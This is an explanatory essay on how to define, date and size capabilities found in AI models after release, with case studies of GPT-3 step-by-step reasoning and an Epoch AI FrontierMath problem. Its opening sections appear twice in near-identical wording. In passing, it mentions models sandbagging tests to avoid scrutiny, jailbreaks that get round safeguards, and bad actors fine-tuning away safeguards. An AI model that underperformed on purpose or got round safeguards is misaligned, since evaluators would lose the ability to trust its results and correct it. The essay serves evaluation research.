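# Measuring how long AI capabilities take to be found after release, and how large they are

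## What a capability finding after release is

A capability finding after release is the discovery that an AI model already in use can do something its developer did not report at release. Such findings are common with large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and other data and then generate text, computer code or images. Engineers train these models and then test them to learn what they can do, because they do not program the abilities in one by one. Users, academic researchers, government institutes and competitors continue testing after release. Some find new capabilities by asking a question in a better way, connecting the model to tools, or trying a task nobody had tried before.

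Measuring how long such findings take, how large they are, or how many are still to come requires fairly exact definitions of a few terms.

### Models, checkpoints and elicitation

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is one fixed version of them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. Anyone can download and keep the weights of an open-weight model, while the weights of a hosted model stay on the company's computers and customers send requests over the internet.

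A prompt is the input to the model, such as a question, instructions, worked examples, a document or a picture. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data. Unlike a prompt or a scaffold, it changes the model's weights.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated sampling (running the same request many times and choosing among the answers) or light further training. Post-training enhancement is a broader term for any technique that raises performance after the main training run, whether for a test or to improve a product.

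Elicitation can affect whether a model solves a problem. Suppose a warehouse holds 38 crates of 24 bottles, 17 bottles break, and the staff pack the rest into boxes of five. A model that has to give the number of full boxes at once, with no working, may get it wrong. Told to work through the problem in steps, the same model with the same weights writes that 38 times 24 is 912, that 912 less 17 is 895, and that 895 divided by five is 179, which is correct. A language model produces its output in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text so far, so each intermediate result it writes becomes an input to the next step. Researchers call this technique of working in steps chain of thought.

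### Why a test score is a lower bound

A tester who had tried only the direct question would have wrongly concluded that the model cannot solve the warehouse problem. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success at a task shows that a model has an ability, but failure does not show that it lacks the ability. More fine-tuning, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might still bring success, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this point commonplace.

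A little notation makes the argument exact. Write s(m, e) for the score that checkpoint m reaches with elicitation method e. The testers try a set of methods T. Other people can eventually draw on a larger set E, which contains everything in T. Then

highest s(m, e) over all e in T ≤ highest s(m, e) over all e in E,

because adding options can never lower a maximum. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation. The checkpoint m is identical on both sides. The set E, however, grows as people invent techniques, so the gap can widen for years while the weights stay exactly as they were on the day of release.

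The inequality assumes that outsiders can do whatever the testers did, which is not always true. A developer may have a version of the model without safety training, or may fine-tune a model that customers can only prompt. Its early test results can then be better than any the public gets.

The choice of method can change a model's score considerably. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart on the harder questions when runs hit by a software defect were excluded, and 14 points apart when those runs were counted as wrong answers. One of the scaffolds also came with a different set of tools, so the experiment does not isolate the effect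 of the loop's design. This hardly matters for the lower-bound argument, since tools are also part of elicitation. A published score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conclude that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

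A model can also fail a test item for more ordinary reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists three: a bad output on that particular run, an ambiguous question, or a scoring program that misread the answer. A model with safety training may refuse a task it could perform. A model may also sandbag, meaning perform below its abilities on a test, perhaps to avoid further scrutiny. From the score alone, a tester cannot tell any of these from a real lack of ability.

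Successes also need checking, because the argument holds only for real ones. The test questions may have been in the training data (data contamination), and some right answers on a multiple-choice test are luck. A harder problem is that the scaffold, rather than the model, may have produced the success. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, into a pipeline for finding security flaws in software, along with hand-written pattern detectors and a prepared collection of attacks. The full pipeline found all nine flaws planted in a target. Without the hand-built parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by making the program crash, and two by the looser standard of pointing to the right line of code. Nine out of nine is a true lower bound for the whole pipeline, but it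 should not be recorded as a finding about the model.

A test that fails to find a capability is still evidence, and its weight depends on how hard the testers tried and whom they were trying to match. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse by people, testers need to consider only what people can get out of a model, so a team that reliably outdid every likely attacker could in principle rule out a danger. They doubt that current testing comes near that standard. Such a test is even weaker evidence about the danger of a system acting on its own, since the system might use abilities that its testers never found.

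### Better use, changed weights and replaced models

Suppose a customer gives a hosted model the warehouse problem in spring and gets a wrong answer, then tries again in autumn and gets the right one. The customer sees only that the product has improved. The improvement could have several causes, and anyone counting findings would need to treat them differently.

A customer may get better results from the same weights, either by learning to ask for steps or because the company now adds that instruction to every request behind the scenes. The developer may also have trained the model further, which changes the weights, or the company may have replaced it with a different model under the same name. Mahran sorts these cases by where one draws the boundary of the thing being tested. If that thing is the bare model, then prompts, scaffolds and tool results are inputs to the same weights, while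 fine-tuning produces a different model. If it is the whole deployed system, changing any of these makes a new system. Findings about released models need the narrower boundary, because otherwise every change of prompt would create a new system with a new release date, and nothing could be discovered after release.

A post-release finding is a capability of a released model that someone first documents after the release date. The clearest case is when someone finds a better way to use the same weights. If a provider puts a new model under an old name, the new model's capabilities do not count as findings about the old one, because the new model is a separate checkpoint with its own release date. Outsiders often cannot tell which of the two has happened. Starace had to settle this for each of the five models. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the plain name is an alias that the provider can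 point at a newer version, so Starace requested a dated snapshot instead. For Anthropic's more recent models, the plain name itself refers to a fixed snapshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had no identifier more exact than its preview name, which Starace lists as a risk for anyone repeating the experiment. Testers can compare the files of an open-weights model to check that nothing has changed, but for a hosted model they ultimately have to rely on the provider's word.

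The definition includes some cases that would not ordinarily be called discoveries. A developer may already have known of an ability, since Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know how their models did on internal tests and leave much of this undisclosed. An outsider's later report still counts as a finding because it is the first public documentation, but the delay then reflects the developer's secrecy as much as other people's ignorance. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, counts only if it reveals an undocumented ability. Otherwise it is a finding about the safeguards. Some findings involve no new technique, as when someone gives an old model a new kind of task with an ordinary prompt and it does well.

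### Fine-tuning, the hard case

Further training that the developer releases as an update is fairly easy to classify, since it produces a new checkpoint. Classification is harder when an outsider briefly trains a released checkpoint on some examples and reports that it can now do something new, because the training may have either brought out an ability that was already in the weights or taught a new one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists how to distinguish "revealed" from "learned" capabilities among its open problems.

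## What a capability finding after release is

A capability finding after release is the discovery that an AI model already in use can do something its developer did not report at release. Such findings are common with large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of text and other data and then generate text, code or images. Engineers train these models instead of coding each function, so they have to run tests to learn what a model can do. Users, academic researchers, government institutes and competitors continue the testing after release. Some find a better way to phrase a question, some connect the model to tools, and some try a task that nobody had tried before.

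Measuring how long such findings take, how large they are or how many are still to come requires fairly exact definitions of a few terms.

### Models, checkpoints and elicitation

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. A checkpoint is one fixed version of the weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. Anyone can download and keep the weights of a released open-weight model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's computers and customers send requests over the internet.

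A prompt is the input to the model, such as a question, instructions, worked examples, a document or a picture. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. Fine-tuning is training on additional data after the initial training. Unlike a prompt or a scaffold, it changes the model's weights.

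Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated sampling (running the same request many times and choosing among the answers) or light further training. Post-training enhancement is a broader term for any technique that raises performance after the main training run, whether for a test or for a better product.

Elicitation can change whether a model solves a problem. Suppose a warehouse holds 38 crates of 24 bottles, 17 bottles break, and the staff pack the rest into boxes of five. A model that has to give the number of full boxes at once may get it wrong. When told to work in steps, the same model, with the same weights, writes that 38 times 24 is 912, that 912 less 17 is 895, and that 895 divided by five is 179, which is correct. The steps help because a language model produces its output in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text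 so far, so it can use each result it has written in the next step. Researchers call this technique chain of thought.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A tester who had tried only the direct question would have wrongly concluded that the model cannot solve the warehouse problem. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success at a task shows a model has the ability, but failure does not show that it lacks it. The model might still succeed with more fine-tuning, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with it, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this point a commonplace.

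A little notation makes the argument exact. Write s(m, e) for the score that checkpoint m reaches with elicitation method e. The testers try a set of methods T. Other people can eventually draw on a larger set E, which contains everything in T. Then

highest s(m, e) over all e in T ≤ highest s(m, e) over all e in E,

because adding options can never lower a maximum. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation. The checkpoint m is identical on both sides. The set E, however, grows as people invent techniques, so the gap can widen for years while the weights stay exactly as they were on the day of release.

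The inequality assumes that outsiders can do whatever the testers did, which is not always true. A developer may have a version of the model without safety training, or may fine-tune a model that customers can only prompt, and its early tests can then score higher than anything the public achieves.

The choice of method can change a model's score considerably. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had different tools, so the experiment does not isolate the design of the loop. This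 hardly matters for the lower-bound argument, since tools are part of elicitation too. A published score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conclude that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

Failures also have more ordinary causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists three for a single failed item: the model happened to give a bad answer on that run, the question was ambiguous, or the scoring program misread the answer. A model with safety training may refuse a task that it could perform. It may also sandbag, meaning perform below its abilities on a test, perhaps to avoid further scrutiny. A tester cannot distinguish any of these from a real lack of ability using the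 score alone.

Successes also need checking, because the argument holds only for real ones. The test questions may have been in the training data (data contamination), and some right answers on a multiple-choice test are luck. A harder problem is that the scaffold, rather than the model, may be responsible for the success. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, into a pipeline for finding security flaws in software, together with hand-written pattern detectors and a prepared collection of attacks. On a target with nine planted flaws, the full pipeline found all nine. Without the hand-built parts, the same model found none when it had to crash the program, and two when it only had to point to the right line of code. Nine out of nine is a true lower bound for the whole pipeline, but recording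 it as a finding about the model would be a mistake.

A test that fails to find a capability is still evidence, and its weight depends on how hard the testers tried and whom they were trying to match. Barnett and Thiergart note that, for misuse by people, testers need to consider only what people can get a model to do, so a team that reliably outdid every likely attacker could in principle rule out a danger. They doubt that current testing comes near that standard. Such a test is even weaker evidence about the danger from a system acting on its own, since the system might use abilities that its testers never found.

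### Better use, changed weights and replaced models

Suppose a customer gives the warehouse problem to a hosted model in spring and gets a wrong answer, then asks again in autumn and gets the right one. The customer sees only that the product has improved. The improvement could have several causes, and they have different implications for anyone counting findings.

When a released model starts to do better at a task, the weights may be the same but better used, because the customer has learned to ask for steps or the company has added a hidden instruction to do so to every request. The developer may also have changed the weights by training the model further, or the company may have put a different model under the old name. Mahran's question of where to draw the boundary of the thing under test helps sort these cases. If the thing under test is the bare model, a prompt, a scaffold or a tool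 result is only another input to the same weights, whereas fine-tuning produces a different model. If it is the whole deployed system, a change to any of these makes a new system. Findings about released models need the narrower boundary, because otherwise every change of prompt would create a new system with a new release date, and nothing could be found after release.

A post-release finding is a capability of a released model that someone first documents after the release date. The clearest example is a capability found by using the same weights better. A capability that appears because the provider replaced the model under the same name does not count, since the replacement is a separate checkpoint with its own release date. In practice, outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has been replaced. Starace had to address this for each of the five models. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku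 4.5, the plain name is an alias that the provider can point at a newer version, so Starace requested a dated snapshot instead. For Anthropic's more recent models, the plain name itself refers to a fixed snapshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had no identifier more exact than its preview name, which Starace lists as a risk for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. Testers can compare the files of an open-weight model, but they have to rely on the provider's word that a hosted model has not changed.

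The definition includes some cases that people might not ordinarily call discoveries. A developer may have known of an ability without disclosing it. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know how their models did on internal tests and leave much of it undisclosed. An outsider's later report still counts as a finding because it is the first public documentation, but the delay then reflects the developer's secrecy as much as outsiders' ignorance. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, counts only if it brings out an ability that nobody had documented. Otherwise it is a finding about the safeguards. Some findings involve no new technique. Someone gives an old model a new kind of task, with an ordinary prompt, and finds that it does well.

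### Fine-tuning, the hard case

When a developer trains a model further and releases the result as an update, the update is a new checkpoint. Classification is harder when an outsider briefly trains a released checkpoint on some examples and reports that it can now do something new, because the training may have either brought out an ability already in the weights or taught a new one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists distinguishing "revealed" capabilities from "learned" ones among its open problems.

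Developers tend to treat fine-tuning as elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines elicitation as finding the score a model can reach with about as much enhancement, including fine-tuning, as a motivated bad actor would carry out. Their reason is that someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights can train them further, and can easily remove the safeguards in the same way. The harm to that person's victims is the same whether or not the model had the ability before the extra training.

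Whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it matters for counting findings. With enough data and computing power, people can train a great many abilities into a model. If all of them counted, there would be no natural limit to what could still be discovered in a released checkpoint, and time to discovery would measure how long it took until somebody did the training. The amount of training helps distinguish the two cases, though there is no agreed threshold. If a few dozen examples are enough, they can hardly have contained the whole ability, but if the job takes a large dataset and a good part of the computing power used for the original training, "taught" is the better word. Barnett and Thiergart point out that fine-tuning can reveal only abilities for which people can supply examples, which excludes those beyond human knowledge. A workable rule is to count light fine-tuning as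 elicitation, report those findings separately from findings on untouched weights, and state how much data and computing power the training took.

### Time, size and the number unfound

Time to discovery is the interval between a stated release date and a stated date of documentation. Both dates involve some choice, since a model may come out in stages and a finding may circulate before anybody publishes it. Many of these intervals have not ended yet. If a checkpoint came out twenty months ago and nobody has documented a certain ability in it, the time to discovery is known only to exceed twenty months. Statisticians call such a case censored. Averaging only the uncensored cases gives too short a figure, because slow findings are the most likely to be missing. Some intervals may also never end, because the model never had the ability, and until someone finds an ability, nobody can tell whether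 it is absent or just undiscovered.

The size of a finding is the elicitation gap it closes. This is easy to state in the units of a single test, but there is no obvious way to compare a rise from 40 to 60 per cent on one test with a rise from 90 to 95 per cent on another. One common unit for such comparisons is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement.

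The number of capabilities still unfound is the hardest of the three to estimate, since nobody can count them directly. One can plot a discovery curve, which shows the cumulative number of distinct findings against time or effort. If the curve flattens, there may be little left to find, or people may have moved on to a newer model. The number of distinct findings also depends on whether a model uses the same capability in two different tasks, which is another of the open problems in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*.

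All three quantities matter to developers before release, when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and try to stay below them by a safety buffer. Shah and colleagues describe this buffer as a margin in computing power or simply in months. A technique found after release can use up that margin and show that the safeguards were too weak. It is unsettled how far testers should go before release to prevent this. Shah and colleagues write that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation is enough.

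## Dating a single finding

Time to discovery is the time from a model's release to the documentation of a finding. Choosing the dates is hard because a model can have several release dates and a finding can be documented more than once. In 2020, users of OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 discovered that it could do arithmetic it usually got wrong if they made it work in steps. The time to discovery for that finding is either one month or more than two years, depending on the dates chosen. In March 2026 an AI model solved an open problem in mathematics, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then found that an older model could solve it too.

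### Start dates and end dates

Developers often announce a family of models in a paper or blog post before outsiders can use any of them. Early access is sometimes by invitation, and the developer may add checkpoints to the family for years. The start date can therefore be the announcement, the first public access, or the release of the exact checkpoint in which someone found the ability.

Only the release date of the exact checkpoint a finding concerns fits the definition of a post-release finding. The announcement date is usually the easiest to look up, but counting from it includes time when outsiders could not run the model and so could not discover anything in it. Counting from first access to the model avoids this, but still makes the interval too long if the checkpoint came out later.

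A finding normally begins in private, when someone gets an output they did not expect. The first public record is a forum post, blog or paper describing it, written by that person or someone else. A controlled measurement comes when researchers test the same checkpoint on the same questions with and without the new technique and score the answers by a fixed rule. Independent confirmation comes when a separate group repeats the measurement.

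The date of first private use matters most for judging the risk of misuse, since a criminal who finds a dangerous ability has no reason to publish it. It is also the hardest date to establish, because private sessions leave no public trace and the first public record usually gives only the latest possible date. Anyone can check the public record, but it often consists of a few striking outputs with no count of the failures. The controlled measurement shows how large the finding is, but it may come long after people have started using the ability.

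### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

OpenAI's researchers presented GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. In June the company gave invited users access to the model through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. People could also use GPT-3 through the "Dragon" mode of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game.

The researchers had found that the model failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, a web page about prompts that make a model reason in steps, dates the discovery that the model could do better to July 2020. Early users of the API and AI Dungeon started a fictional dialogue with a character and had the character work through the problem step by step. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and academic groups later rediscovered it under other names.

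Gwern also suggests why the ability stayed hidden, though part of this is speculation. People seldom write out all their working in the texts GPT-3 learned from, so unless a prompt steers it towards doing so, GPT-3 guesses the answer immediately, without written intermediate results to build on. Splitting the problem into easier steps helps because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time gets all five steps of a problem right about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it gets all five right about 95 per cent of the time.

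The forum post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes one early attempt, in which the author used AI Dungeon to try to get GPT-3 to add a list of numbers recursively, by adding the first number to the sum of the rest. The author asked GPT-3 to break the task into steps and prompted it again when it explained one of them badly. The author then ran two instances, one to return the first item of the list and one to keep a running total. This worked on small sums, though the author had to request a new reply twice because GPT-3 gave a non-answer. The model struggled with large additions.

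The post is good evidence that people were using the technique, but it doesn't show how often it worked. One commenter put the opening question to the game and got a useless reply, and the author answered that one has to keep the conversation going. Another warned that the examples people shared would tend to be those where it was hardest to see how much of the work the human had done.

The academic record starts in February 2021, when Reynolds and McDonell published a prompt that told the model to solve a problem by splitting it into steps, but gave no scores for it. At the end of November 2021, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) reported controlled tests of a "scratchpad", a space where the model writes intermediate results before its answer. With four worked examples in the prompt, the scratchpad raised a 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials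 from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent. These were not GPT-3 models, so the result dates the method but not the finding about GPT-3.

Even a controlled test can miss an ability because of its scoring rule. Nye and colleagues also asked a model to predict the output of short Python programs by tracing them line by line. The model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name, so it scored roughly zero under the original rule. When the researchers accepted the value under that name, the model scored 26.5 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when it predicted the output directly.

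*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the technique widely known when it first appeared in January 2022. It compared giving models eight worked examples with the reasoning written out to giving them the same examples with only the answers. On MultiArith, a set of school word problems that take several steps, including the reasoning raised the score of a GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, from 33.8 to 91.7 per cent. But OpenAI did not release that model until March 2022, and *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* presents it as one of the latest versions of GPT-3. Wei and colleagues revised their paper after January, and one caption cites results as of May 2022, so these GPT-3 scores almost certainly come from a revision. Combining them with the January date would place the measurement before the model's release.

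In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that a model could do without the worked examples. Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, let it write out its reasoning, then sent a second request to extract the final answer. This raised text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. They also tested davinci, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They ran the tests in April and May 2022. The MultiArith scores, in per cent, were as follows.

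| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

The added sentence also improved the original model, davinci, but by much less than the headline figure. On MultiArith's 600 problems, davinci went from about 20 correct answers to 114, while text-davinci-002 went from about 106 to 472. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on data collected up to June 2021, nearly a year after users had started sharing step-by-step prompts. The details of that data are not public, so later training may account for some of the difference between the two models. Kojima and colleagues argue from OpenAI's published description of its instruction training that the company had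 not specially designed the model for multi-step reasoning.

The three smaller original GPT-3 models barely improved with the added sentence, scoring between 1.3 and 2.0 per cent without it and between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent with it. Among the original models, "GPT-3 can reason in steps" was therefore true only of the largest, although OpenAI had announced them all together.

Kojima and colleagues also addressed the concern that the human's prompt was supplying the answers. They used the same sentence for every question, so it could not contain hints about a particular answer. They then tried misleading and irrelevant sentences on text-davinci-002. Accuracy was 15.5 per cent with "Abrakadabra!" and 18.8 with "Don't think. Just feel.", close to the 17.7 for the question alone. It was 72.2 with a prompt that Reynolds and McDonell had published in 2021, more than a year before anyone published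 a score for it.

Independent confirmation is harder to date, because the two main papers have close ties. Gu was on the same Google research team as Wei and colleagues, and Kojima and colleagues thanked Wei for discussions and reused the eight worked examples. A clearer case came in November 2022 with *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, in which another group used an automated search to find a longer step-by-step sentence that raised text-davinci-002 to 82.0 per cent. This confirmed the effect on the 2022 model but not on the 2020 one, davinci. OpenAI withdrew davinci from its API in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer repeat the test on it.

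### How the intervals compare

The next table gives the number of calendar months from each start date to each end date. The private and public dates share a row because they cannot be separated here, as the evidence for the early sessions is what users said about them. A negative number means the documentation came before the checkpoint.

| End date | From the GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | From first access, to davinci (June 2020) | From the release of text-davinci-002 (March 2022) |
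|---|---|---|---|
| Users find and describe the technique (July 2020) | 2 | 1 | −20 |
| Reynolds and McDonell publish a prompt without scores (February 2021) | 9 | 8 | −13 |
| Nye and colleagues measure the scratchpad on other models (November 2021) | 18 | 17 | −4 |
| Wei and colleagues first post their paper (January 2022) | 20 | 19 | −2 |
| Kojima and colleagues test both checkpoints (May 2022) | 24 | 23 | 2 |
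| Another group tests text-davinci-002 (November 2022) | 30 | 29 | 8 |

For the original model, the interval ranges from 1 month to 29 depending on the end date, while the choice between announcement and first access changes it by only a month. Several of these figures also pair a checkpoint with a test that did not include it, such as the interval from the release of davinci to the tests by Nye and colleagues. If the end date must be a controlled measurement of davinci itself, the interval is 23 months, using the measurement by Kojima and colleagues.

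Matuschak's research notes, *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, count 19 months from the GPT-3 paper to the one by Wei and colleagues. (By the calendar it is 20, and 19 from the opening of the API.) He treats this as a case study in AI risk, because a publicly released model turned out a year and a half later to be much more capable than people had thought, so it may be impossible to evaluate models reliably before release. The July 2020 reports weaken one part of this account, since they show that some users knew within weeks. OpenAI's tests had missed the ability whichever end date one uses, so the reports do not help the developer's case. They also show that hobbyists can know about an ability long before researchers measure it. General coverage was slower still. Gwern's list of links on the subject, *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, includes Reisner's article "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally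 Invented AI Reasoning", which appeared in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, 70 months after the API opened.

Much of the spread comes from combining two different waits. Write R for the release of the checkpoint, V for the date when somebody invented the method, and D for the date of documentation. If the method came after the release, then

D − R = (V − R) + (D − V).

The delay consists of the time from release until the method existed and the time from then until somebody documented its effect on this checkpoint. For davinci, if the tests by Kojima and colleagues are the end date, the 23 months split into 1 month for users to invent the technique and 22 for researchers to measure it on the model. Dating the invention to Wei and colleagues would instead give 19 and 4, and wrongly suggest that most of the delay came before anyone had the idea.

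If the method is older than the checkpoint, the whole interval is a delay in applying something already known. This was true of text-davinci-002 and of every later model, many of which developers have trained to reason in steps without a special prompt. A developer can remove this kind of delay by trying all known methods before release, but that does not protect against methods invented later.

### The first FrontierMath Open Problem

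A finding can also be credited to the wrong model. FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's benchmark of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch created the benchmark partly because earlier AI solutions, such as those to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had been hard to put in context.

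Epoch AI announced a pilot set of 14 *FrontierMath* problems in early 2026. Its staff had tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, using simple prompts in the ordinary web apps. Both models could generally solve "warm-up" versions with known answers. On the real problems, they sometimes kept trying numerical optimisation where a conceptual idea was probably necessary, and sometimes recognised the problem as open and gave up. Epoch thought the models might need far more time and resources to solve the problems, and it was building a scaffold to provide them.

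In March 2026 Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of the benchmark's problems. The problem was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who could not prove it then or in several later attempts. It was in the lowest of the benchmark's four grades of importance, "moderately interesting". Another user, Geby Jaff, obtained a solution shortly afterwards. Epoch then tested other models on the problem in its own scaffold, and three solved it at least some of the time: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the last two at high reasoning settings.

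Barreto and Price had shown that GPT-5.4 Pro could solve the problem, but not that earlier models could not. Epoch's test showed that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026, before GPT-5.4 Pro, could also solve it. A list of first solutions would credit GPT-5.4 Pro, even though an older model already had the ability and nobody had documented it.

The release date of the oldest model known to have solved a problem is the latest possible release date for the first model able to solve it. Testing more old models can move that date earlier but never later. Here it moved by weeks, though it might move further. Epoch does not list GPT-5.2 Pro or Gemini 3 Deep Think among the solvers, but their poor results on the pilot set came from simple prompts, so they are weak evidence of what the models could do in a scaffold.

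A failed re-test is also weak evidence, because a model that can solve a problem may still fail by chance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that, as of July 2026, a model gets four runs on each problem, with up to a million tokens (small pieces of text) of output per run and access to Python, a command line and web search. If an old model solves a problem in one run out of ten, the chance that all four runs fail is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 per cent, so the testers would wrongly record it as unable about two times out of three.

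A successful re-test can mislead, because the model may have found a published solution. Epoch retires solved problems from the benchmark for this reason. An old checkpoint's weights cannot contain a solution that appeared after its training ended. But Epoch has published the full conversation in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem, and a model with web search might find it. Anyone who re-tests old checkpoints now to date this ability would have to block web search or at least check what the model read.

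The testers also know more than the discoverers did. When Epoch ran Opus 4.6, its staff knew that the problem had a solution and that an AI model could reach it. Epoch estimates that very likely at least 10 per cent, and probably less than 40 per cent, of the benchmark's problems have no solution of the required form, so someone working on an open problem in February 2026 had reason to stop early. The re-test is good evidence that Opus 4.6 had the ability at release, but it does not show that anybody would have found it sooner by trying a little harder.

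A reader commenting on Epoch's announcement raised the same worry that GPT-3's early users had faced. He compared the result to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues, and suggested that the people prompting GPT-5.4 Pro had found a sequence of prompts that led it to the answer. The best evidence against this is that three more models succeeded in Epoch's scaffold, which gives each model the same set-up, so human steering is unlikely to explain the ability. The scaffold results don't show how much Barreto and Price contributed to the original solution, but readers can judge that from the published conversation.

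This case has several possible end dates too. Barreto and Price obtained the solution before Epoch announced it. Under the July 2026 procedure, Epoch notes on a problem's page when the verifier accepts an AI solution, but adds it to the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it. Brian plans to write the solution up for publication, which would add another date.

### A rule for reporting

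Anyone who reports a time to discovery should give the release date and the documentation date, and say what kind of date each one is. They should also name the exact checkpoint and give the date the method was invented. If the date of first private use is unknown, they should write "no later than" followed by the date of the first public record.

For the original GPT-3, the entry would list davinci as the checkpoint and June 2020 as the release date, with access by invitation. It would list July 2020 as the date users first described the method, and April and May 2022 for the first controlled measurement of that checkpoint. The size would be the rise on MultiArith from 3.3 to 19.0 per cent with one added sentence, or from 8.1 to 44.3 per cent when the worked examples included the reasoning. A reader could then calculate the interval from release to the first description (1 month) or to the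 controlled measurement (23 months).

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro would have separate entries for the same problem, since each checkpoint has its own release date. The entry for Opus 4.6 would list February 2026 as the release date, March 2026 as the documentation date, and Epoch's scaffold as the method. It would also include the fact that another model had already solved the problem. If someone later shows that an even older model can solve it, that model gets a new entry, and the date of the first known solution stays the same.

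## Catalogues of findings compiled afterwards

Each finding gives only one delay, so estimating a typical delay requires many findings. The easiest way to collect them is a retrospective catalogue, a list compiled after the findings were made. One of the best documented covers AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which Paul Erdős posed across more than 1,000 papers. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, set up the catalogue as a public wiki.

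The wiki relies on an older website. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom began gathering Erdős problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). His site marks each problem as open or solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,179 problems there in early 2026, 483 of them solved. It warns that "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. A problem marked open may therefore already have a published solution, which causes much of the trouble with the catalogue.

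### What one row records

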